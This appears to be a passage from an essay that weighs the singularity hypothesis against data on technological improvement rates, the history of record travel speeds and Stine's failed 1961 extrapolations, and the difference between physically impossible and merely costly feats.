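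One of Farmer and Lafond's minor results bears on the singularity hypothesis. Each forecast assumed that costs would fall at a constant percentage rate, so if technologies generally accelerated, actual costs should have been lower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, costs tended to be slightly higher than forecast. The evidence for a slowdown is weak, because few records are long enough to test this and many of the chemical ones end around 1972, but the results don't support the idea that acceleration is normal. Farmer and Lafond also mention studies of computing over longer periods that found super-exponential improvement, as Kurzweil did.

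### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Technologies chosen because data on them are available may not be typical. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover every technology by sorting US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. The domains contain 97 percent of the US patent system, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

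Nobody has performance records for most of these domains, so Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patent citations. In 30 technologies with good records, researchers had found that performance improved faster where patents cited patents central to the citation network, perhaps because such fields benefit more from advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula to those 30 cases and applied it to the rest.

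The estimates run from 1.9 to 228.8 percent a year, with a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The mean is misleading because a few very fast domains pull it up. More than 60 percent of the domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, so the median is below that. Only 201 domains, or 11 percent, improve faster than the study's estimate of 36.5 percent for integrated chips, and most of those are software and algorithms. MIT News, reporting on the version published in 2021, gives a slightly narrower range, from 2 percent for mechanical hair-removal and wrinkle treatments to 216 percent for systems that exchange information over several channels.

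Robotics improves by 18.5 percent a year, which is faster than most technologies, since the median rate is below 12.5 percent. The journalist Christopher Mims nevertheless used the study to lower expectations about robots, noting that 18.5 percent sounds high but is slightly below the average of 19 percent. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes his newspaper column.

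According to the blog, all these estimates should be treated with caution. The highest ones need the most caution, because earlier work had measured rates of 3 to 65 percent a year in 28 domains, and an estimate of over 200 percent is far outside the range the researchers could check. That estimate is also for a type of software, and Singh told MIT News that people had rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. The study is good evidence that most technologies improve much more slowly than chips, because similar rates appear in Smil's figures and in Farmer and Lafond's. It is weaker evidence that software improves fastest, which matters here because AI is mostly software.

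### Why chips improve faster than furnaces

One explanation for the gap is that, for physical reasons, some design changes improve performance more than others. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) compares chips with blast furnaces. When a chip's features shrink, signals travel shorter distances and more transistors fit into the same space, so the number of computations per second in a given volume grows with the cube of the reduction. Making every feature 10 percent smaller raises performance by about 37 percent. A blast furnace improves as it gets bigger, because its output depends on its volume and its cost depends mainly on its surface area. Output per dollar is therefore proportional to the furnace's linear size, so a furnace that is 10 percent larger in each dimension produces only 10 percent more per dollar.

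The number of interacting parts also affects how fast a technology improves. When parts interact, an idea that improves one may make others worse, and engineers can use it only if the machine as a whole improves. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines designed to carry power can't be as modular as chips, because their parts have to match each other electrically to transfer power well and many must do several jobs to keep the machine a reasonable size. Side effects such as corroding battery electrodes also take up much of the designers' time. Whitney's argument gives Kelly's distinction a physical basis. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, extended their measurements from information to energy technology and suggested that interactions between parts slow improvement.

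Basnet and Magee combine the two causes in one formula:

rate of improvement = *K* × *A* / *d*

*K* is the growth rate of a common pool of technical ideas, *A* is the exponent from the scaling law, and *d* is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, counting the part itself. Suppose the pool grows by 12 percent a year. A chip with an *A* of 3 and a *d* of 1 then improves at a rate of 0.36, which compounds to 43 percent a year. A furnace with an *A* of 1 and a *d* of 4 improves at 0.03, or 3 percent a year. The values of *d* are invented, but the example shows that modest differences in design can produce the whole gap between chips and steel, even if both industries have equally clever engineers and access to the same ideas.

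The model also explains why improvement is exponential. New ideas come from combining old ones, so the pool of ideas grows faster as it gets larger. But if each combination can use a basic idea only once, the possibilities run out. Ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023 combinations, and growth follows an S-curve until science produces an eleventh basic idea, which roughly doubles the limit. In simulations that started with five basic ideas and rarely gained a new one, growth repeatedly stalled, and its long-run rate fell from about 12 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

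Money and expectations also play some part. Kelly doubts that Moore's law was simply a self-fulfilling prophecy, because makers of batteries and solar panels would have loved to fulfil a similar one. But he reports that IBM increased the storage density of hard disks by about 25 percent a year for 35 years, then aimed for 60 percent when smaller competitors began to catch up. By the late 1990s, density was growing by more than 100 percent a year.

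Production may matter for a similar reason. For many products, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, an industry whose total output doubles every two years will cut costs by about 11 percent a year, and one that takes ten years to double will cut them by only about 2 percent. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and found that these curves predicted costs about as well as a plain exponential trend. The two patterns are hard to tell apart because total output usually grows exponentially too. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. If production does drive costs down, some technologies improve slowly partly because the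 world isn't building much more of them.

### When one fast curve is enough

The large differences between fields count heavily against the strong form of accelerating change, in which technology as a whole follows smooth curves like that of computing. They also undermine Kurzweil's estimate that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, unless most progress consists of computing. Scientific American describes the economist Robert Gordon's view that the key technologies of modern life were all in place by 1970, and that computing power has been the only notable exception since.

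Kurzweil replies that his law applies only to information technologies, and that fields such as medicine come under it as they turn into information technologies. Limiting the law in this way is consistent with the data, but it excludes most of what people eat, live in and travel by. The claim about fields such as medicine is doubtful. Cheap sequencing turned the reading of genes into an information technology, but testing a drug still requires giving it to patients and waiting to see whether they get better.

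A better reply is that fast technologies can replace slow ones. According to Supply Side Liberal, narrow technologies are often close substitutes, so one that improves quickly can go unnoticed for years and then soon take over. Farmer and Lafond consider solar modules that start out three times as expensive as a rival whose price never changes. If the price of the modules falls 10 percent a year, it matches the rival's in about 11 years, and buyers benefit from any further decline. This works only if the newcomer can do the same job, so a video call can replace a business flight but software can't replace corn.

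The objection is weakest against the intelligence explosion, which needs only one technology to improve quickly. A machine that designs better machines doesn't depend on better steel or faster aircraft. To apply the objection here, a critic would have to show that the cycle of self-improvement depends on a slow technology. It might not if it runs entirely on existing chips, but it would if it needs new chip factories and a growing supply of electricity, because buildings and power stations improve slowly.

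Even if the loop avoided them, the first superintelligent machine would have to work with the furnaces, aircraft and power stations people had already built. How soon it changed anything outside computing would depend on whether it could speed up progress in the slow fields.

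## The comparison with travel near the speed of light

Record travel speeds rose at an accelerating rate until the late 1960s, when they nearly stopped rising. Because no vehicle can travel faster than light, several writers have compared the growth of technology or machine intelligence with the growth of speed, but they draw quite different conclusions from the comparison.

Walsh uses the comparison to argue that intelligence may have limits. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. A thinking machine must obey physical laws too, although Walsh expects much higher limits for an electronic machine than for a brain. Intelligence may also have limits that are not stated in any basic law. His example is Dunbar's number, a link between brain size and group size in primates which suggests that people can maintain only 100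 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think that it is far below one.

The physicist Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, is much more confident. He defines the singularity as the point where advances in technology become essentially infinite, and says it will never occur. When wind makes a bridge resonate, the swings grow exponentially, but the bridge breaks long before they reach the Moon. He thinks all growth meets some limit like this. Some limits are fundamental, since no engineer can make a spaceship go faster than light. Others depend on resources. A bridge from New York to Paris would break no law of physics, but no country could afford 3,600 miles of towers and spans.

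In The Technium, Kelly discusses a chart by George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, that plots the top speed of human vehicles on a logarithmic scale. The top speed rose steadily for a couple of centuries and then levelled off. Whitesides noted that vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold gains resumed. Reaching it from the speed of the fastest crewed flight so far would take between four and five such gains. Kelly called their resumption a "big if" and bet against light speed this century.

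### A limit that intelligence cannot move

In its strongest form, the comparison is harder to answer than the argument from diminishing returns. More or better researchers might overcome diminishing returns, but they can't change a law of nature. If nothing can travel faster than light, no superintelligence can build a ship that does. A growth curve that crosses such a limit must be wrong beyond it, however well it fits past data. Thinking machines also take up space, use energy and send signals, so physical law limits them too.

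*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) sets out formal limits on the growth of a machine's capability. If a machine has limited energy and power, there is a maximum amount of information it can store and a maximum speed at which it can process it. If its capability also grows at a rate no more than proportional to its current level, it can't become infinite in a finite time. But these conditions still allow exponential growth for as long as the machine can keep converting processing into capability, which is enough for Vinge's version of the singularity.

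In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. He points out that the universe is expanding too quickly for a traveller moving at the speed of light ever to reach an edge. He also suggests that the constants of nature may be changing, though physicists have no accepted evidence for this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also accepts that physics limits superintelligence, but considers it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, partly because more computing power lets machines think faster.

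Yampolskiy is right that we learn very little from the existence of a limit unless we know how far away it is. The history of speed is useful here because people used it to make a forecast, and we know what happened next.

### The curve that predicted Sputnik

In 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speed of the fastest vehicles over time. The Wright brothers had flown at 60 km/h in 1905, and a Lockheed jet passed 1,000 km/h in 1947. Pilots broke the record four times in 1953 alone, ending at 1,215 km/h. Extending the curve implied that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h or 23 times the 1953 record, within four years. According to The Technium, the curve also implied that vehicles would escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards.

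The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959. The forecast was much more accurate than most experts' predictions. Even after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium in Philadelphia expected the first crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine asked a range of scientists and predicted the first crewed satellite in the 1970s. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969.

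The story has probably become more impressive with retelling, since people tend to remember forecasts that come true. Kelly exaggerates when he writes that none of the technology for these journeys existed in 1953. Germany's V-2 rockets had exceeded 5,000 km/h in 1944, and both superpowers were developing larger missiles. The Air Force researchers were also advocates who, according to Stine in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, drew the curve to convince people that spaceflight was coming and that the Air Force should act.

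In an essay excerpted from a longer one of May 1961, the rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine accuses science-fiction writers of being too conservative. His curve of top speeds starts in 30,000 BC, when people could run at about 10 mph. Horses raised the top speed to 30 mph, trains to 128 mph by 1905, and aircraft to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Each kind of vehicle improved rapidly and then levelled off, but another took over, as in the series of S-curves that Kurzweil later described for computing.

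Stine's combined curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so it was super-exponential. He extended it and found that it became vertical by 1982. He therefore predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by that year, and worried that even this might be too cautious.

Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would do it, but he reasoned that a major scientific breakthrough had to be coming because the curve became vertical. Ord, like Solomonoff, draws the opposite lesson and treats an infinity as a sign that the model has broken down. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, found many of the key ideas of the singularity in Stine's essay, but also thought it illustrated well how simplistic extrapolation goes wrong.

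### Fifty-seven years without a new record

The crew of Apollo 10 set the crewed speed record on 26 May 1969, reaching 24,791 mph relative to the Earth's surface on their way back from the Moon. In April 2026, the four astronauts of Artemis II travelled farther from the Earth than anyone before them, but they missed the speed record by 127 mph, according to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026). The two speeds are so close because a capsule falling back from the Moon reaches roughly the same speed whatever technology is on board. (The crew's patches read "Mach 39", but Mach numbers depend on the local speed of sound. At sea level, the same speed would be Mach 32.)

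The fastest spacecraft is the uncrewed Parker Solar Probe, which reached 430,000 mph on 24 December 2024. NASA's *Parker Solar Probe Makes 28th Close Pass of Sun* reports that the probe matched this speed in June 2026 and will do so again on future passes. Most of that speed comes from the Sun's gravity rather than the probe's engines, and it is measured relative to the Sun, not the Earth.

The table compares these speeds with the speed of light, which is about 671 million mph.

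| Traveller | Speed (mph) | Share of light speed | Doublings short of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and rider (about 2000 BC) | 30 | 0.0000045% | 24.4 |
| F-100 jet (1953) | 755 | 0.00011% | 19.8 |
| Apollo 10 (1969) | 24,791 | 0.0037% | 14.7 |
| Artemis II (2026) | 24,664 | 0.0037% | 14.7 |
| Parker Solar Probe, no crew (2024) | 430,000 | 0.064% | 10.6 |

The top speed of human travel took about four thousand years to rise from that of a horse to that of Apollo 10. This took fewer than ten doublings, half of them in the final 16 years. If speed had kept doubling at the rate of those 16 years, it would have reached the speed of light around 2016, so relativity would certainly have stopped the growth by then. But growth stopped in 1969, when relativity added only about one part in a billion to the energy a spacecraft needed.

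The uncrewed speed record kept rising, but slowly. The Helios 2 probe reached about 157,000 mph in 1976, so the record grew by about 2 percent a year from then to 2024, within the 1.5 to 3 percent range that Smil found for energy, materials and transport.

### Stine's other curves

Stine claimed that all trend curves would become vertical before 2000, and he gave six more examples. His lifespan curve implied that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The oldest of these people are only 25, too young to test the prediction, but nothing so far suggests that they will avoid dying of old age. US life expectancy rose from about 70 years in 1961 to about 79 in 2024, less than a year and a half per decade.

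According to Stine's population curve, Earth would have too little room for everybody early in the twenty-first century. He thought the other trends ruled out birth control as a solution, but his curve, like von Foerster's, failed because people chose to have fewer children.

Stine also thought that historical cycles were getting shorter. Rome took about eight centuries to rise and fall, whereas the British Empire broke up within years. This compares Rome's whole history with only the end of the British Empire. There is no agreed way to measure such cycles, so the forecast can't really be checked.

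The energy curve failed by the widest margin. Stine expected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates. The average person now uses about 2,500 watts, while the Sun generates about 4 × 10^26 watts, so the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 10^23. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s.

The speed forecast depended on this one. In *STINE*, a mailing-list post with an extract from his book *The Spike*, the writer Damien Broderick (1997) estimated that a 100-ton ship travelling at 99.99 percent of the speed of light would have energy equal to more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still roughly the energy the world now uses in a thousand years.

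Stine's curve for knowledge showed a super-exponential rise in what young people had to learn before they could earn a living. In 1961 he put the requirement at 12 years of school, or 16 and more for a profession, and the figures are much the same today. The burden did grow for researchers. Baird says physicists need several more years of work after a doctorate to catch up with even a narrow field. But they have coped by specializing and working in larger groups, rather than by continually extending their studies.

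Only the curve for computer circuits kept rising steeply. Stine put the number of circuits in the human brain at four billion and thought that one large computer, or several linked ones, might match it by 1970. He was decades too early, at least for a single chip. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and chips passed four billion only in the early 2010s. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so chips went through 25 doublings while crewed speed did not go through one. (Matching the brain is another matter. It has about 86 billion neurons, and a neuron does far more than a transistor.)

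Drawing one curve through the histories of quite different technologies, which Broderick blames for the failures, can't be the whole problem. Kurzweil's chart of computing does the same, and computing kept getting exponentially cheaper for decades after he drew it. In 1961, Stine thought all seven of his curves were rising in the same way, so he couldn't tell from their shape which one would last.

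Stine never really recanted. His 1986 sequel left out the most extravagant trends and predicted that within a century people would be "many, rich, and largely in control of the forces of nature". When Broderick (1996) asked him about the old forecasts, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

### Why speed stopped rising

Passenger aircraft are the clearest case, because airlines have to recover the cost of speed from their customers. In IEEE Spectrum, Smil calculates that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 percent a year between 1900 and 1958, from ocean liners at 35 km/h to the Boeing 707 at 885 km/h. Speeds have hardly changed since. The Geography of Transport Systems lists the 707 at 897 km/h and the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2012, at 902 km/h. If the earlier growth had continued, airliners would now fly at about 36,000 km/h, faster than a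 satellite in low orbit.

Going faster takes more energy. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* revisits a 1950 paper in which Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán compared ships, trains, cars and aircraft. They divided each vehicle's power by its weight and top speed, which gives the energy needed to move a unit of weight a unit of distance. Among the best vehicles, this energy rose roughly in proportion to speed, so a vehicle twice as fast used about twice as much energy to move the same weight the same distance. Engineers have since made all kinds of transport more efficient, but faster travel still takes more energy.

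Each doubling of speed, meanwhile, saves less time than the last. A flight from London to New York takes about 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, doubling it again saves about an hour and a half, and the next doubling saves about 45 minutes. If each doubling also takes twice as much energy as the last, passengers soon become unwilling to pay for it.

Concorde, which flew from 1976 to 2003, tested that willingness. According to Mental Floss, it burned 46.85 pounds of fuel per mile and had 100 seats, whereas the 787 burns 18.7 pounds and has 291. Concorde used about seven times as much fuel per seat to fly about twice as fast. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over their land because of the noise. In the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the engineer Mark Drela calls the noise "pretty much a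 show-stopper". He adds that modern jet engines reach their peak efficiency at lower speeds than older ones, which encourages manufacturers to build slightly slower aircraft.

Demand for faster crewed spaceflight also ran out. A rocket has to lift its own fuel, so each increase in speed takes more fuel and costs more than the last. The United States had ground-tested nuclear rockets about twice as fuel-efficient as chemical ones, but the government cancelled the programme in 1973, when no approved mission needed them. These rockets might well have broken Apollo 10's speed record, though they would not have come anywhere near the speed of light. Crewed spaceflight stopped getting faster because of costs and a lack of demand, which makes it more like Baird's bridge to Paris than like his spaceship.

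### What speed can and can't tell us about AI

The top speed of crewed vehicles stopped rising almost 15 doublings short of the speed of light, which is a reason to be wary of extrapolation. Showing that AI is far from its own limits would therefore not show that it will keep improving. Ord lists several ways in which an intelligence explosion could stop early. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on. The available training data may lack information that an AI needs, or the AI that starts the process may have some flaw that its successors can't overcome.

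But sceptics cannot use the comparison to predict when growth will stop. In 1961, anyone who knew relativity could reject Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed, but could not have used it to predict that the record would stall at 24,791 mph. In 1953, relativity gave no reason to doubt the Air Force's forecast, which turned out to be right.

People who expected an early end to progress in chips were repeatedly wrong. The Technium reports that IBM scientists gave Moore's law ten more years in 1978 and another ten in 1988. Gordon Moore expected it to end when chip features shrank to 250 nanometres, a point the industry passed in 1997. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later declared the law over after a fifty-year run. Knowing that chips had limits did not help people predict when progress would end.

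It is more useful to ask whether each improvement makes the next one cheaper or more expensive. Faster vehicles generally need more energy, whereas smaller transistors were faster and cheaper, and used less power. Moore joked that if aircraft had improved like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes, but would be the size of a shoebox. AI resembles both vehicles and transistors, because it runs on chips but companies have also improved it by spending much more on computing. They will keep doing so only while they expect the results to be worth the cost.

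A better AI can help build its successor, whereas a faster aircraft doesn't help much in designing the next one. Stine extrapolated a curve without a mechanism that would keep it rising. His failure therefore counts heavily against forecasts that rely on curves alone, but much less against Good's argument, which proposes a mechanism.

A technology can also change history without getting close to a physical limit. Apollo astronauts travelled to the Moon and back at less than 0.004 percent of the speed of light. Machine intelligence could stop just as far below its own physical limit and still far exceed human intelligence, though Walsh is right that nothing guarantees this.

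## What is proven impossible and what is only slow or costly

Physical law keeps every spacecraft below the speed of light, but cost and weak demand have kept crewed spacecraft below 0.004 percent of it. People, including those on both sides of the singularity debate, call both kinds of limit "impossible", even though a proof that nobody can ever do something is very different from the fact that nobody has done it yet.

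### Four grades of impossibility

The firmest impossibilities are mathematical. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Each step with those tools solves at most a quadratic equation, so they can produce only lengths that can be written using arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would require the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of the cubic equation 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0 and can't be written that way. Greater intelligence can't change this. But the proof covers only that task with those tools, and Archimedes could already trisect any angle by putting two marks on the ruler.

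Physical law rules out a perpetual-motion machine that gives out more energy than it takes in, however good the design or large the budget. Baird writes that generators can get more efficient but will never create energy out of nothing. This impossibility is a little less certain than a theorem, because it depends on experiments and physicists have revised their laws before. Still, the conservation of energy has held up in every test since the 1840s.

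Resources rule out other projects, such as Baird's bridge from New York to Paris. The crossing that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau cost about $19 billion for 34 miles. At that price per mile, the 3,600 miles to Paris would cost about $2 trillion, and the real price would be far higher because the Atlantic is more than three kilometres deep on average. But limits of this kind can move. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is seven times as large after a century, and someone might find a cheaper way to build in deep water. (Growth would not help with another of Baird's examples, a solid-gold skyscraper that reaches the Moon, since the Earth's crust doesn't contain enough gold.)

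Other technologies are possible but slow to arrive, or too few people want them. Baird lists flying cars, hotels on the Moon and underwater cities among the things our grandparents expected. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew a car with detachable wings in 1949, and US regulators approved it in 1956, but he never got enough orders to mass-produce it.

### At the speed of light and just below it

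People who compare runaway technology with travel near the speed of light sometimes treat both as impossible. In fact, nothing with mass can *reach* the speed of light, but it can get as close as its energy supply allows. An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

(*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light, and *γ* (gamma) is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. The table gives the energy for one kilogram and compares it with the world's energy supply in 2025. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts that supply at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules. The last column is for a 100-tonne ship.

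| Share of light speed | *γ* | Energy of 1 kg (joules) | World energy supply needed for 1 kg | World energy supply needed for 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.005 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 24 seconds | 28 days |
| 50% | 1.155 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 12 minutes | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 2.294 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.7 hours | 19 years |
| 99% | 7.089 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 8 hours | 91 years |
| 99.9% | 22.37 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 28 hours | 320 years |
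| 100% | infinite | no finite amount | none is enough | none is enough |

These figures leave out wasted energy and the energy needed to stop at the destination. Even with those added, enough resources could get a kilogram to 99 percent of light speed, but reaching 100 percent is physically impossible.

The light-speed limit can't be derived from Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², even though that formula differs from the correct one by less than 1 percent at a tenth of light speed. According to Newton's formula, 4.5 × 10^16 joules, about 40 minutes of the world's energy supply, would bring a kilogram to the speed of light, and more energy would make it go faster.

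Some people object to the light-speed limit on the grounds that experts once said nobody would fly faster than sound. Gibbs (1997), in a physics FAQ on faster-than-light travel, replies that rifle bullets had broken the sound barrier long before aircraft did, so the doubts were only about controlled flight. Aircraft needed more thrust and better aerodynamics to get through the pressure waves that build up near the speed of sound, but no such waves build up near the speed of light. To a traveller at 99.9 percent of that speed, everything feels just as it would at rest, and light still moves ahead at full speed.

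For most purposes, being close to the limit is nearly as good as reaching it. A ship cruising at 99 percent of light speed would reach the nearest star, a little over four light years away, about 16 days after light that left at the same time. Stine's near-infinite speeds were physically impossible, but that doesn't rule out such a ship.

Physicists already bring protons very close to the speed of light. In the chain of accelerators that feeds the Large Hadron Collider, described in CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017), an early machine brings protons to 91.6 percent of light speed, and the next one to 99.93 percent, at an energy of 25 billion electronvolts. The collider itself was designed for 7 trillion electronvolts, at which a proton moves at 99.9999991 percent of light speed. That last 280-fold increase in energy adds less than a tenth of a percent to the speed. Particle physicists generally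 think about a particle's energy instead of its speed, according to the guide, because energy has no upper limit.

Particle accelerators are a real example of Ord's problem with measures that are not similar. Since CERN's 25-billion-electronvolt machine started up in 1959, accelerators have enormously increased the energy of their protons but barely increased the protons' speed, which cannot exceed the speed of light. A measure of progress may therefore level off only because it has an upper limit.

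Protons are also extremely light. The collider's two beams together weigh about a billionth of a gram. Giving every proton in a kilogram of hydrogen as much energy as a proton in those beams would take more than a year of the world's energy supply.

### Carrying the fuel

A rocket needs far more energy than the table suggests, because it must also accelerate the fuel it will burn later. Forward (1995), in *A Transparent Derivation of the Relativistic Rocket Equation*, derives the ratio between a rocket's mass at the start and its mass once it has reached speed *v*:

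starting mass / final mass = [(1 + *v*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*)]^(*c*/2*w*)

If the exhaust speed *w*, measured from the rocket, is a tenth of light speed, the exponent is 5. To reach 90 percent of light speed, the rocket then needs a ratio of starting mass to final mass of (1.9/0.1)^5 = 19^5, or about 2.5 million. Newton's physics would give only about 8,100. A rocket that also has to stop needs the same ratio again for braking, so its total ratio is the square of this one.

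| Speed reached (share of light speed) | Starting mass for each kg that arrives | The same, if the rocket also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 kg | 7.4 kg |
| 50% | 243 kg | 59 tonnes |
| 90% | 2,500 tonnes | 6 billion tonnes |
| 99% | 312 million tonnes | 9.7 × 10^19 tonnes (more than the Moon) |

The result depends heavily on the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust at 58 percent of light speed, which an antimatter rocket might achieve, the ratio for reaching 90 percent of light speed falls from 2.5 million to 13. With the best chemical rockets, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, the ratio has more than 42,000 digits. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, a number with 81 digits, so a chemical rocket could never carry enough fuel to reach 90 percent of light speed, although no law of nature forbids that speed.

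*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching small probes with electromagnetic guns or lasers, so that they carry only the fuel they need to slow down. Each probe would deliver a 30-gram machine with an AI on board that could build copies of itself from an asteroid. The probes would weigh 35 tonnes with fission engines and travel at 50 percent of light speed, 15 tonnes with fusion engines at 80 percent, or 5 kilograms with antimatter engines at 99 percent. The paper aims to show that a civilization could spread between galaxies fairly easily, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens.

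"Eternity in Six Hours" is named for the six hours of the Sun's output that it would take to send fusion probes to every galaxy they could reach. A civilization that had surrounded its star with solar collectors could easily supply that much energy. At the rate people use energy now, the same amount would last about 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Even one fusion probe would need a year and a half of the world's energy supply, before any losses in the launcher.

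Armstrong and Sandberg would build the collectors from material mined from Mercury. They calculate that taking the planet apart would take only 31 years, because each new collector would power more mining. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. They write that showing such machines are compatible with known physics "is the easy part", and that working out when or whether anyone could build them is much harder.

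### What the laws allow

Philosophers call something *nomologically possible* if it is consistent with the laws of nature. This is narrower than logical possibility, which requires only that a description not contradict itself. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, not nomologically possible.

We can't tell whether a law of nature prevents something just from the fact that it has never happened. A standard example compares two spheres a mile wide, one of solid gold and the other of enriched uranium. Neither has ever existed. No law prevents the gold sphere, and it is only by accident that nobody has collected enough gold. The uranium sphere could not exist, because a far smaller lump would set off a nuclear chain reaction.

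Nomological possibility takes no account of money or time, so a bridge to Paris is exactly as possible in this sense as a boat to Paris. The physicist Michio Kaku tries to add the time. In Prospect's *The impossible made possible* (2008), he sorts the technologies of science fiction into three classes:

- Class I violates no known law and may arrive within decades or a century. His examples include starships, force fields and invisibility.
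- Class II also seems to violate no law, but might take centuries or millennia. It includes time travel and shortcuts through space called wormholes.
- Class III violates the known laws, as perpetual-motion machines and seeing the future would.

Putting a technology in Class III is a claim about physics, while choosing between Classes I and II is mostly a forecast. Such forecasts are uncertain. Kaku expected growth in computing power to flatten out by 2020 because transistors a few atoms thick would leak electrons, but chipmakers found ways to keep it growing.

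Class II includes technologies that physicists don't know to be forbidden but haven't shown to be possible. Gibbs notes that a usable wormhole would need matter with negative energy, which may not exist in the required form. He adds that physicists can't guarantee that light speed will remain a limit in a complete theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, because they don't have such a theory.

Kaku himself once mistook a difficult problem for an impossible one. He used to teach his optics students that invisibility was impossible because of Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters a material. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College made an object invisible to microwaves by surrounding it with rings full of tiny circuits. Snell's law still holds, but Kaku had applied it without noticing that he was assuming a uniform material, and the rings weren't uniform.

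The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that anything the laws of nature allow is achievable, given the right knowledge. His example is a simple nuclear-fusion reactor, which was beyond existing technology but which physicists were confident no law forbade. As Barnum (2012) explains in a review also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch reasons that every regularity in nature has an explanation. If people could never achieve something, however much they knew, that would itself be a regularity, and its explanation would be a law of nature forbidding it.

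In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch proposed that physicists restate all their fundamental theories as claims about which transformations are possible and which are not. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) defines a task as possible if the laws of physics allow arbitrarily accurate approximations to a "constructor" for it, roughly a machine that can perform the task and remain able to do it again. This definition makes the ban on perpetual motion precise, but it sets no limit on the time or resources a possible task may take.

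The main objection to using Deutsch's principle as a forecast is that it doesn't limit how long it takes to find out how to do something. Physicists had been trying to build a fusion power plant for about sixty years when he wrote his book, and the principle would have been just as true if they had needed six thousand years. Deutsch partly answers this in a passage quoted in the online notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, which applies the principle even to tasks with a given time and given resources. But that time is how long the task takes someone who already knows how to do it.

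The singularity hypothesis is largely a claim about how fast people and machines will make discoveries. Deutsch's principle gives its advocates a reason to think that a great deal remains to be achieved, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's argument that each discovery is harder than the last, because physics can permit a discovery that is still ruinously expensive to make.

### "Nobody has done it, so it is impossible"

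The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistaken claims that something was impossible in a 1962 essay, reprinted online as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He blamed them on two failures. In a failure of nerve, critics have the relevant facts but can't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, critics don't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

His example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who he says "proved" that flight was impossible. Newcomb's claim was narrower. In October 1903 he allowed that the twentieth century might discover new forces that would carry people between continents, but he doubted that anyone could build a successful flying machine with the materials and power sources of the time. He also pointed out that as a flying machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. This is true, but it doesn't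 put the limit below the weight of a person. Two months later the Wright brothers flew in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine, so even the narrower claim was wrong.

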